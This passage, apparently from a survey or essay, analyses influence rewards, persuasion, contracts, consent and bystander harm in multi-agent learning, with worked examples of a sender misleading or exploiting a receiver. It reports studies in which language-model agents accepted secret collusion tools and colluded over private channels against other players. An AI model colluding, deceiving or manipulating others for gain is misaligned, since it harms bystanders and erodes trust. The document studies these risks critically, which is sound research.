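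### Messages that J can ignore

In their second experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave every agent a communication channel. At each step, each agent sends one symbol, which the others receive at the next step. There is no penalty for sending a symbol, and the symbols have no built-in meaning. Each agent's network has one output for actions, which is trained only on the reward from apples, and one for symbols, which can also be trained on the influence reward. The influence reward is the same KL divergence as before, with K's last message in place of K's action.

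They gave two reasons why this kind of influence should help J. Nothing forces J to act on a message, so J can ignore K if the message is worthless. And since J's actions are trained only on J's own reward, J will learn to react to a message only if doing so increases that reward.

The freedom to refuse does deal with the simplest kinds of harm. In the original Left/Right example, K can mislead J only because J hasn't yet learned that Left always pays. Once J learns this, it will go Left whatever K signals, and K's influence reward will fall to zero. If the paying side changes from round to round and only K can see it, J has a reason to listen. But K couldn't gain for long by lying every time, because the symbols have no fixed meaning and J would learn to do the opposite of what K signals.

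But K can still mislead J some of the time. Suppose K tells the truth in 60% of rounds. J earns an average of 6 by following K and 5 by ignoring it, so J follows, and K misleads it in the other 40% of rounds. If K can pick up the 10 that J leaves behind in those rounds, K earns an average of 4 per round, compared with nothing if it were always honest. K's influence reward is the same either way. As long as K sends two signals equally often and J always follows them, the reward is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however truthful the signals are. J's freedom to ignore K guarantees only that J does no worse *on average* than it would by ignoring K, which is a much weaker condition than every message being useful.

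Even the weaker guarantee requires J to have finished learning. If K changes its code faster than J can adjust, J will keep reacting to messages that are no longer useful. The guarantee also fails if J has some other reason to respond, such as the influence reward that J received in the best Cleanup setting of the first experiment. And it assumes that K can only send messages. If K can also lock J in a box, it can make J worse off for ignoring it.

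Jaques and colleagues added the condition that the agents meet repeatedly. A speaker that lies will lose its influence over time, but that prospect doesn't deter lying in a single encounter. Changing partners may also weaken this protection. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models in four social dilemmas and found that cooperation based on repeated play deteriorated drastically when the models' partners varied.

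### What the communication experiment found

Agents rewarded for influencing others through their messages learned faster than agents with the same communication channel but no such reward, and had higher group rewards for most of training in both Cleanup and Harvest. Without the influence reward, agents barely used the channel. This agrees with the economic theory of *cheap talk* (free, non-binding messages), according to which self-interested agents communicate less as their interests diverge.

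The influence was also rare, exceeding an agent's own average in fewer than 10% of steps. Those were the steps in which speakers' symbols and listeners' next actions were closely linked. Jaques and colleagues interpret this as selective listening, with J reacting only when a message is worth reacting to.

The main evidence that listeners benefited is that, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more often tended to earn more reward themselves. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup (about 45% shared variation) and 0.34 in Harvest (about 12%).

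This is what one would expect if the messages were useful, but it doesn't show that they caused the higher rewards. The 100 combinations differed in their training settings, and a setting in which agents learn well could raise both their rewards and their responsiveness to messages. A capable agent may also react more to everything it observes, including messages. And a minority of the messages could be harmful even if the overall correlation is positive. A more direct test would replay the same moments of a game with random messages in place of K's and compare J's later rewards.

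The experiment also gave K little reason to mislead anyone in Cleanup. In the best setting there, environmental reward had zero weight for K's messages, so they were trained on influence alone and K gained nothing from sending J away from an apple. The messages worked impressively well without that reward, but a K that profits from J's mistakes would be a harder case.

### The obedience constraint

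Economists study this harder case as *Bayesian persuasion*. A sender, K, can see something that the receiver, J, can't. Before seeing it, K commits to a rule for what it will say in each situation, and J knows the rule. J then works out what each message implies and does whatever is best for itself.

K's messages can be treated as recommended actions without limiting what K can achieve. The *obedience constraint* requires that following each recommendation be J's best choice, given what the recommendation tells J about the situation. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

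the sum, over situations s, of P(s) × p(K recommends a in s) × [ J's payoff from a in s − J's payoff from a′ in s ] ≥ 0

where P(s) is the probability of situation s. K chooses the rule that is best for K among all the rules that satisfy this.

In the standard example, a professor (K) writes letters of recommendation for students, and an employer (J) decides whom to hire. One third of the students are strong, and only the professor can tell which. The employer gets +1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody. The professor gets 1 for every student hired. Without letters, the employer would lose 1/3 per student by hiring everyone, so it hires no one.

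Suppose the professor recommends every strong candidate and half of the weak ones. Recommended strong candidates and recommended weak candidates then each make up 1/3 of all candidates. Hiring on a recommendation is therefore worth 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, the same as not hiring, so the constraint is satisfied. The last column of the table gives the professor's average influence reward, assuming that the employer does what is best for itself and hires when indifferent.

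| Whom the professor recommends | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The strong candidates | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.637 |
| The strong and a quarter of the weak | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.693 |
| The strong and half of the weak | 2/3 | 0 | 0.637 |
| Everyone (the employer ignores the letters) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the professor's favourite rule, the employer complies willingly, could refuse at any time, understands exactly what the letters mean, and ends up with the same 0 it would have had without them. Honest letters would have given it 1/3. So willing compliance doesn't show that J has gained anything. (If the professor recommends slightly less than half of the weak candidates, the employer strictly prefers to comply, but its gain is tiny.)

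The influence reward doesn't help here, because it is the same for honest letters as for letters that leave the employer with a payoff of 0. It is highest when the professor recommends half of all the candidates. The professor could do that by recommending three quarters of the strong candidates and three eighths of the weak ones, and the employer would again comply and get 0. A bonus equal to the employer's gain over having no letters would distinguish the cases, because it would be 1/3 for honest letters and 0 for the professor's favourite rule.

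### Obedience for agents that learn

The calculation above assumes that K announces its rule and J believes it. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted the constraint to agents that have to learn about each other from experience. They note that the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues lacks this constraint, and present their version as a remedy.

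In their setting, K sees the whole state of a game and sends J a message at every step, and J acts on the message and its own limited view. The probability of each situation is replaced by how often the agents reach it, and J's immediate payoff by its expected return from then on. Messages also no longer have to name actions. With only as many messages as actions, J tends either to follow K completely or to ignore it, and K's early mistakes make J more likely to ignore it. Once J ignores all messages, K has no reason to make them informative, and neither agent can change this by altering its own behaviour alone.

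The extended constraint therefore compares messages. For every message m that K might send and every other message m′,

the sum, over states s, of (how often s occurs) × p(K sends m in s) × [ J's expected return in s if it reacts to m − J's expected return in s if it reacts as it would to m′ ] ≥ 0

When K sends message m, J must do at least as well by reacting to m as it would have done by reacting to a different message. K loses reward whenever its messages fail this test. To apply the test during training, K's learning algorithm needs access to J's policy and a separate network that estimates J's returns. J makes the final decision, but the designer still needs an estimate of J's welfare.

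Lin and colleagues ran the letter example with at least 15 random seeds per method and counted the failed runs. When they trained the professor by ordinary policy gradients with no constraint, the employer learned to ignore the letters and both got nothing. With the constraint, communication worked, but the professor learned the rule that was best for itself and took most of the benefit. The employer did best under an older method called DIAL, which trains the professor to be helpful by passing the employer's learning signal back to it.

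In Lin and colleagues' second game, *Reaching Goals*, J moves around a small grid looking for a green apple that it can't see. K can see the apple, but is rewarded only when J reaches a red apple elsewhere. K has to give J enough useful information to keep it listening, while steering it past the red apple as often as possible. The method that combined the constraint with an improved learning rule for K worked on 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids. They measured success mainly by K's reward, and also reported the two agents' combined reward. K's reward fell when J could see more for itself, which suggests that much of K's success depended on J's limited view.

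They acknowledge that the constraint is weak and leaves the receiver at a disadvantage, and offer two ways to strengthen J's position. One is to require that J gain by some margin. For example, if hiring on a recommendation had to be worth at least 0.1 more than not hiring, the professor could recommend only 35% of the weak candidates. In the experiments, larger margins and heavier penalties made the professor more honest, but only until it was already very honest.

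The other is for J to think further ahead. An employer could turn down everyone, even candidates it would be willing to hire, until the professor's letters improved. Under the professor's favourite rule, the employer loses nothing by doing this, because it was getting 0 anyway, while the professor loses 2/3 per candidate. A learner that treats K's behaviour as fixed won't discover this strategy, because it never considers how K would respond.

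### Obedience to a false belief

The obedience constraint protects J only to the extent that J's beliefs are accurate. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender that can also choose a *framing*, such as a slogan, which shifts what the receiver believes before any message arrives. The constraint there uses the receiver's shifted belief instead of the true probabilities.

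Suppose a brochure convinces the employer that half of the candidates are strong, when the true figure is still one third. The professor can now recommend everyone. The employer expects a payoff of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 from hiring them all, so the constraint holds and the employer complies. Its actual payoff is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, which is worse than if it had never heard from the professor.

The belief may only need to change slightly. If the professor recommends all the strong candidates and half of the weak ones, an employer who puts the share of strong candidates at 0.33 will ignore the letters, but one who puts it at 1/3 will follow them. In a courtroom example with the same structure, Dütting and colleagues show that a change of that size in the judge's belief raises the prosecutor's expected payoff from 0 to 0.66.

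They also showed that language models can search for effective framings. In a case study about a fictional clothing brand, GPT-5.2 predicted what a target group of customers would believe after reading a slogan and a product description. Its predictions were close to the pooled judgements of 55 people on the text used for this comparison. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote the text repeatedly, and both found versions that scored better for the brand than the original, even though the score penalised inaccuracy. The customers in this part were simulated, so the result is better evidence of what the search can find than of how real buyers would respond.

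### Contracts that J can reject

J can object to messages only by ceasing to listen, but it can object to a contract before the game begins. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a stage to the start of a game in which one agent proposes a contract and all the others accept or reject it. The contract specifies how much reward the agents will transfer to one another depending on what happens, and it can include a transfer on signing. If any agent rejects the contract, they play the original game without it. If everyone accepts, the agents can still take any action, but the transfers happen automatically.

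Suppose the players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. A lone defector now loses 1.5 instead of nothing, and its partner loses 1.5 instead of 3. Cooperating is now better for each player whatever the other does, so both cooperate. Each then loses 1 instead of 2, which gives both a reason to sign.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If all agents can see the full state of the game, one agent proposes the contracts, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* gives the group the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan is its best response to the others' plans from every point in the game onwards, which rules out threats an agent would have no reason to carry out.

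In the proof, the other agents reject any contract that gives them less than they would get without one. The proposer keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. It can propose a contract that heavily penalises any departure from the best joint plan, and charge the others a signing fee equal to everything they stand to gain.

In the prisoner's dilemma, K could add a fee of 0.99 to the contract above. J would then lose 1.99, which is still less than 2, and K would lose only 0.01. Christoffersen and colleagues call this outcome "clearly unfair" in some settings. A designer could limit the size of the transfers, but that might rule out the contract that is best for the group. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't reliably help either. An agent may then steer the game towards states where it can get more by rejecting the next proposal, which can reduce the group's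 total reward.

The researchers tested contracts in five games with 2, 4 and 8 agents, with five runs per condition. They designed the contracts by hand and left one number for the agents to choose. In Cleanup, this number was a payment of up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste removed, and in Harvest it was a charge of up to 10 for picking an apple in a sparse area. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance stuck behind slow cars could pay them to let it through. The cars would lose time by giving way, so they would have no reason to agree without a payment.

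Standard learning algorithms worked well with contracts in the simpler games but less well in Cleanup and Harvest with more agents. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents in two stages. The agents first learned to act under randomly drawn contracts, and then, with that behaviour frozen, learned which contracts to propose and accept. In nearly every condition, these agents earned a higher total than selfish agents or agents that could send each other gifts. In the three more complex games, they usually did at least as well as a single program controlling all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples that selfish agents rarely got in each other's way.

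Two details limit what we can conclude about J from this. The results are group totals, so we can't tell from them how much the agents that accepted a contract gained. Also, during the second stage of training, only two randomly chosen agents other than the proposer decided whether a contract passed. This made it easier to explore different contracts, but in a game with eight agents, the other five could have a contract imposed on them without a vote.

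Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler contract, in which agents agree once, before the game, to exchange fixed shares of their future rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a third is the smallest share that removes the incentive to defect against a cooperator, since the player then loses 1 whether it cooperates or defects. Any larger share makes cooperating strictly better. The formula is the same as for a prosocial agent with m = 1/3, but here each agent takes on the other's losses because it expects to come out ahead, so no designer has to give it a concern for others.

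Voluntary arrangements also seem to work well for language models. All six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in the unmodified dilemmas. Contracts and *mediation* were the most effective of four ways of supporting cooperation. In mediation, players may hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. Contracts and mediation both leave each player free to act as it would have in the original game.

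### What consent requires

A J that follows a recommendation or accepts a contract has agreed, but in ethics and law agreement counts as valid consent only under further conditions. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) collects the main ones for use in systems of interacting agents. The person consenting must communicate their consent, be free from coercion, have true and complete beliefs about what matters to the decision, and be mentally fit and paying attention. They must also meet any legal requirements, such as a minimum age. The party asking must not mislead them or hold them in its power.

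These conditions cover J's information, its competence and the quality of its alternatives. The obedience constraint partly ensures that J is informed, since J has to know what K's messages imply, but an employer misled by a brochure would satisfy the constraint without being properly informed. Competence is doubtful in an agent early in training, because its acceptances are close to random. If J must accept K's terms or lose nearly everything, it is free to refuse only in a formal sense, whether K created that situation by a threat or found J already in it.

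Singh criticises much current computing practice on similar grounds. Under the doctrine of "notice and choice", a company tells people what it will do with their data and asks them to click "accept". People accept because the terms are complicated and they can't negotiate, so the click is poor evidence that they understood or wanted the terms. An agent's acceptance of a contract could be just as uninformative if its training rewarded accepting for its own sake.

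It's debatable whether any of this applies to a program that collects apples on a grid, which has a reward function but may have nothing resembling beliefs or a will to respect. Singh has in mind agents that act for people, such as an app that posts a photo of its user with her friends. The friends' consent matters there, whatever their own software agents would accept. When J acts for a person, its agreement should count only if it reflects what that person would agree to.

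### Benefit without consent

A condition that rewards K for J's gains doesn't depend on how K produced them. Suppose J is about to pick the last apple in a patch in Harvest, because it hasn't learned that patches grow back only if some apples remain. K falsely signals that the patch is already empty. J goes elsewhere, the patch recovers, and J ends up with more apples than if it had picked the last one. Value influence would reward K for this deception. The extended obedience constraint might not prevent it either, because J's reaction to the signal served J better than the alternative.

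Philosophers call interference with people for their own good *paternalism*. John Stuart Mill opposed most of it in *On Liberty* (1859), but he accepted seizing a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. By that reasoning, K's deception is easiest to defend when J is mistaken about the facts and K can't correct the mistake in time. If K could have signalled that the patch needs to recover, J would have gained as much without being deceived.

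The harder case is a J that knows the facts and still disagrees. Suppose J can have one apple now or, by leaving the patch alone, three apples 50 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three later apples are worth about 1.8 apples now, so waiting is better. At 0.95 they are worth about 0.23, so picking now is better. If J discounts at 0.95 but the designer calculates J's value at 0.99, K will earn a bonus for tricking J out of an apple that J had good reason, by its own standards, to take.

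Requiring that J be free to refuse would handle this case better, if K also had to be truthful. J would hear about the three apples and still pick the one apple. But a designer who thinks J's discount factor is a defect, perhaps an accident of training, may not want J's judgement to be final. K might also learn to change what J wants so that J stops refusing, which would defeat the purpose of letting J refuse.

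### Consent without a fair share

J can also agree to a deal with full information, gain from it, and still have a complaint. Suppose K finds J trapped in the box, through no fault of K's. J's value is 2 inside and 10 outside. K offers to open the box in exchange for apples worth 7.9 to J. J accepts, because leaving with 2.1 is better than staying at 2. J gains 0.1 and K gains 7.9. A gated influence reward would also give K its full bonus, since J's behaviour changed a great deal and J's value went up.

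Alan Wertheimer, whose account of coercion appeared earlier, discussed such cases in a later book, *Exploitation* (1996). He argued that a transaction can be exploitative even when both parties consent and both gain, if one of them takes an unfairly large share. If K had walked past the box, it would have exploited nobody, yet J would have been worse off. If walking past is permissible, it's hard to explain why helping J but demanding a lot in return should be worse. Singh's question is about the same kind of case, since it asks whether it is right to rely on consent from someone who is desperate.

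A designer could require K to leave J with at least half of the gain from any deal. K would then have to let J keep 4 of the 8 points that freedom is worth, and would still gain 4 itself. But suppose that opening the box takes time worth 5 points to K. Receiving 4 points wouldn't make up for that, so K would leave J inside. Without the rule, J could have given K 6 points, and both would have been better off. The designer could subtract the value of K's time before splitting the gain, but K would then have a reason to exaggerate it.

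Changing who makes the offers may work better, because much of K's advantage comes from proposing first. In the letter example, the professor commits to a rule and the employer can only respond. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the advantage of proposing first from the advantage of knowing more. It treats persuasion as a negotiation over the rule, in which the employer ignores the letters if the two sides fail to agree.

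They tested the idea by having OpenAI's o3 model, told to be rational and self-interested, play both sides of a repeated version of the game. As in the letter example, the two sides had 2/3 of a point to divide. When the same side always made the proposals, it averaged 0.66 and left the other with almost nothing. When the sides took turns, the one whose proposal was accepted averaged 0.49, which left the other about 0.18. The right to make a counter-offer therefore gave the weaker side a real share of the gain, which the right to refuse alone had not. However, the results with alternating offers varied a lot, and there were only 12 runs for each condition. The runs also test how a model reasons about a negotiation, which may differ from what agents learn by trial and error.

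## Benefits to the influenced agent at the expense of others

Benefit conditions, contracts and the freedom to refuse all protect J. If other agents share the environment, K can satisfy all of these safeguards by harming one of those agents and giving J a share of the gains.

### Paying J to harm a bystander

Suppose J controls a valve. Opening it costs J nothing, sends K water worth 5, and floods the field of a *bystander*, an agent K isn't trying to influence. The bystander loses 10. J normally leaves the valve shut, so K offers it 2 to open the valve, and J accepts.

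| Agent | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| K | 5 − 2 = +3 |
| J | +2 |
| Bystander | −10 |
| Total | −5 |

J ends up 2 better off than if K had done nothing, so K earns a bonus for raising J's value. The deal also satisfies the obedience constraint, because J knew the terms and could have refused. The earlier test for separating gifts from advice doesn't rule out the deal either, because J gets the payment only by choosing to open the valve.

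A benefit condition can make bribery more common. Suppose the water is worthless to K, but K receives 10 times the influence reward and J opens the valve only when bribed. Under the ordinary influence reward, K would settle into bribing J about 45% of the time. K also earns the reward when it makes no offer, since J's behaviour then departs from its average. If K receives the reward only when J does better than its average, making no offer earns nothing, and K bribes J about 82% of the time.

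In some games, K and J can gain together only at someone else's expense. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies games in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In such a game with three players, two can both gain by forming an alliance and taking from the third.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) noted that most work on collusion between AI systems was speculative or used simple settings, and that few researchers had proposed remedies. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would agree to collude. Under their definition of collusion, the colluding agents gain and the others lose. A benefit condition checks whether J, the influenced agent, gains, but not whether others lose.

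In the experiments, one of four players was offered a secret tool, either a private channel or a strategic hint. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse. The standard offer described the tool as unfair to the other players, yet ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When a neutral description mentioned neither unfairness nor working against other players, these two accepted between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the tool. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted when the wording was neutral. Removing only the statement that the advantage was unfair had less effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused both tools, and Qwen2.5-72B still refused the private channel.

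Four small models also played full games. In a text version of Cleanup, players outside the alliance almost stopped scoring once it had formed. Equality of rewards (1 is an even split) was 0.94 without a tool, 0.79 with the hint and 0.67 with the private channel. These games used only three random seeds. In the other game, a bluffing contest, the hints told partners to spare each other, so the experiments are better evidence that models will accept such a deal than that they would come up with one themselves.

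Refusal blocked some alliances. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted, and Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. J's freedom to refuse can protect bystanders if J objects to harming them, but an agent trained only on its own reward has no reason to object.

### An assistant that serves one user

K can also harm bystanders just by helping J, without making any deal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant (K) that learns to help one user (J) while a bystander moves around in the same space. The study tests what happens to the bystander when K's reward depends only on how J is doing. It doesn't test any of the influence bonuses, because the assistant gets no influence reward and the user follows a fixed method for choosing its actions.

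Yang and colleagues measure how an agent is doing by its *empowerment*, the information that its actions carry about its future states:

empowerment in state s = I(the agent's next H actions; the state H steps later), starting from s

Here I is mutual information, as in the influence reward, but it is measured between an agent's own actions and what happens next rather than between K's actions and J's. Suppose a bystander is equally likely to step in any of four directions. If each step leads to a different square, its empowerment over one step is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If boxes surround it, every action leaves it in the same place and its empowerment is 0.

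The experiments used a simpler estimate over three steps. A program tried each possible first action many times, chose all other moves at random, and measured how well the first action predicted the agent's final position.

*Bystander disempowerment* compares a trained assistant with a reference assistant:

disempowerment = bystander's total empowerment with the reference assistant − bystander's total empowerment with the trained assistant

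Both totals cover the whole episode, with later steps discounted. If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Call an action a *tradeoff* if, compared with the reference assistant's behaviour, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, added up over the episode with discounting. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all other differences between the two assistants. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if

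η × δ > ε

If η is 5 and δ is 0.2 nats, for example, the bystander loses at least 1 nat from the tradeoffs, so it is worse off overall unless the assistant's other effects make up for that. The theorem is little more than the statement that the bystander loses if its losses exceed its gains, and it can't be used to predict how often this will happen.

Yang and colleagues built a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a goal, earn 1 point for reaching it, then get a new one. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts with disempowerment.

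| What the assistant can do | Maximising user's empowerment | Pursuing user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made a significant difference only for the two more capable kinds of assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant maximising empowerment has less reason to freeze it. Greater capability sometimes reduced harm. Among assistants maximising empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's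 way.

In the layouts with the most disempowerment, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there. Leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which could free the bystander by accident.

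The disempowerment rates of 27% to 96% count any drop in empowerment, however small, so a rate near 50% could mean that assistants helped bystanders about as often as they hurt them. The layouts were also unusual, because the user always started next to boxes that could trap it. The range therefore isn't an estimate of how often assistants harm bystanders in general. In a separate set of 110 layouts, where agents had to fetch a key before reaching their goal, the assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 (96%).

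### A rule against harming anyone

A designer could extend the benefit condition to everyone, so that K earns a bonus only if J gains and nobody loses. Rohin Shah's objection to Ward's definition of manipulation suggests that this wouldn't work, because K could never earn the bonus. In the discussion of *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Shah argued that "every action reduces someone's expected utility, from Omega's perspective", where Omega is an imaginary being that can predict everything. He then conceded that a message to one person need not be manipulative if only that person's utility counts, and narrowed his objection to communication with groups.

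Suppose K tells ten drivers that a bridge is closed. Nine switch to another road and save an hour each. The tenth always takes that road, and the extra traffic delays her by ten minutes. A rule against harming anyone would forbid the announcement.

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) apply similar reasoning to almost everything people do. Driving to the supermarket slightly changes the traffic, which can change when other people conceive children, and therefore who is born. Those children will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others, and nobody can foresee which. If reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them, the possible harms outweigh equally likely benefits, and people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and use it to challenge common views about the wrongness of doing harm.

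K could have the same problem if it gives extra weight to harm, as Richens and colleagues recommend. Suppose an action makes 50 bystanders better off by 1 each and another 50 worse off by 1 each. The gains and losses cancel out, but an extra harm weight of λ = 1 makes the total −50, so K won't act unless acting is worth more than 50 to it. Discounting reduces the problem for distant effects. With γ = 0.99, an effect 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. But discounting helps less in a crowded game of Harvest, where K affects many agents almost at once.

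*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, discusses David O'Brien's suggestion for avoiding paralysis, which is to apply a strict rule only to harms that someone intends or uses as a means, and to weigh other foreseen harms against the benefits. An assistant that freezes the bystander to keep it out of the user's way uses the harm as a means, whereas one that happens to stop on the bystander's goal does not. But the flooded field in the bribery example is also a side effect, so K would still need a way to weigh the bystander's loss against its own gain and J's.

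### Weighing gains against losses

Suppose K starts with 20 points, J with 0 and the bystander with 30. The table applies four possible rules to the original bribe and to a version where the water is worth 15 to K.

| Rule | Water worth 5 | Water worth 15 | What the designer must compare between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare must not fall | Forbidden | Allowed | The sizes of their gains and losses |
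| The lowest score must not fall | Allowed | Allowed | Who is worst off |
| No bystander may lose more than 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Each agent's loss with a common limit |
| K must fully compensate bystanders | Forbidden | Allowed, if K pays the bystander 10 | Nothing, if they all value the payment |

Counting total welfare stops the original bribe, but it lets K flood the field without compensation whenever the water is worth more than 10. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this rule in the 106 layouts mentioned above, rewarding the assistant for the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell. Yang and colleagues note that there is no obvious right way to set the weights.

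When agents share one task, the designer can measure the loss in task performance instead of adding up separate rewards. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measure collusion by how far a coalition's actions lower the team's score. They gave pairs of language-model agents a private channel and found that most of the 19 models colluded to some degree without being told to. In other tests, agents often planned to collude but then acted cooperatively, so reading their messages isn't enough to tell whether they did any harm. The method requires an agreed team score, which K, J and the bystander lack if their interests conflict.

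A rule that protects the worst-off agent allows both bribes because J starts with the lowest score and gains 2. If J and the bystander swapped starting scores, the rule would forbid both. The rule also lets K take almost anything from better-off agents as long as J gains a little and still has the lowest score.

If the rule limits each bystander's loss, K can get around it by spreading the harm. If 100 bystanders each lost 0.1 in the flood, the total loss would still be 10, but no one would lose more than 1. MacAskill and Mogensen raise a similar problem for ignoring very unlikely harms. Suppose a button's chance of killing one person is just low enough to ignore. Someone who then learns that it could kill a million people with the same probability should clearly reconsider. A sensible limit therefore has to depend on how many agents could lose and how much, which again requires adding up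 their losses.

The designer could instead count only *expected* losses, so that K may take a risk if every agent can expect to gain. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian if that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town might have a better chance of survival with this ambulance, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. Others may reasonably disagree, because everyone could prefer the ambulance before knowing who would be hit. But if a game assigns positions at random, counting only expected losses could let K ruin one agent in every episode as long as each agent gained on average.

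Compensation requires the least comparison, because each agent only has to judge its own outcome with and without the deal. When the water is worth 15, K can give J 2 points and the bystander 11, leaving everyone 1 or 2 points better off. When it is worth 5, K's gain is smaller than the bystander's loss, so no such deal is possible.

However, agents can use payments to harm one another. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with two drivers heading towards each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. Both get nothing if both swerve, and each loses 10 if neither does. The first driver can make a binding promise to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight.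 Swerving could then leave the first driver worse off than a crash would, so it will go straight whatever the second does. The second driver has to swerve and gets 0, while the first gets 2 and never has to pay.

Geffner and colleagues propose limiting how much players can promise in each round and allowing another round only if everyone agrees. Suppose a joint action would give one player 10 points and take 3 from another. The first player can promise the second 1 more point in each of six rounds, leaving the first with 4 and the second with 3. If either player departs from the plan, both go back to what they would have done without a deal. Geffner and colleagues prove that, with few exceptions, this method can support any outcome that has the highest possible total and leaves every player better off than before. The proof assumes that players can transfer points without loss, and it doesn't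 show that learning agents would find such an agreement.

Under this method, anyone who might lose can stop the process, whereas the bystander to K's bribe cannot block it. But if every affected agent could veto K's actions, the driver on the busy road could block the announcement about the bridge until the other nine paid her for her ten-minute delay.

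## Estimating how well the influenced agent is doing

To make K compensate a bystander, the training process needs an estimate of the bystander's loss, and to reward K for J's gains, it needs an estimate of those gains. It can estimate J's welfare by reading J's actual rewards, applying K's reward function to J's situation, inferring J's preferences from J's behavior, asking J, or measuring how many options J has. The later methods need less access to J's rewards but depend on other assumptions.

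### J's own rewards

In a simulation, the training process generates J's rewards, so it can use them directly. It usually trains a *critic*, a neural network that predicts an agent's return from the current situation. In *centralised training*, one process trains all the agents using information they won't have once they act alone.

The estimate is correct if J's reward captures what matters to J and the critic has been trained on enough examples of the situations it compares, including those that follow actions K rarely takes. The critic predicts what J will earn with its present skill. If J hasn't yet learned to pick apples, the critic predicts about the same reward for J inside the box as outside, so K gets almost no reward for letting it out.

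Outside a simulation, J's rewards may not be available. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. An experiment in which agents read each other's rewards therefore doesn't show that they could cooperate without that information.

### K's rewards applied to J's situation

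Mohamed and colleagues have K estimate what it would have earned in J's place. During training, K receives every agent's observations and actions but only its own rewards. It trains a *reward model*, f, by minimising

½ × the average of [ f(K's observation, K's action, K's next observation) − K's reward ]²

and then applies the same model to J:

estimate of J's reward = f(J's observation, J's action, J's next observation)

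This is possible because each agent's observations are centred on that agent, so eating an apple looks much the same from either agent's position. If K and J have the same reward function, the result approximates J's actual reward. Otherwise, it is the reward K would have received in J's position.

K also needs to have had the experience itself. An agent that only cleans would gradually forget how much reward an apple gives, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded moments and keeps training on them. The social preference stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the reward model learns.

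K then keeps a running total for J, in which older rewards fade:

J's running total = γλ × the previous total + the latest estimated reward

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. This total makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look badly off, even though apples will soon grow for it. An optional *look-ahead* corrects for this:

J's estimated welfare = J's running total + w × γ × V_K(J's next observation)

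V_K is K's own critic, applied to J's view of the game. The weight w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) puts the two terms on the same scale, because an agent that earns 1 point at every step has a value of 1/(1 − γ) and a running total that approaches 1/(1 − γλ).

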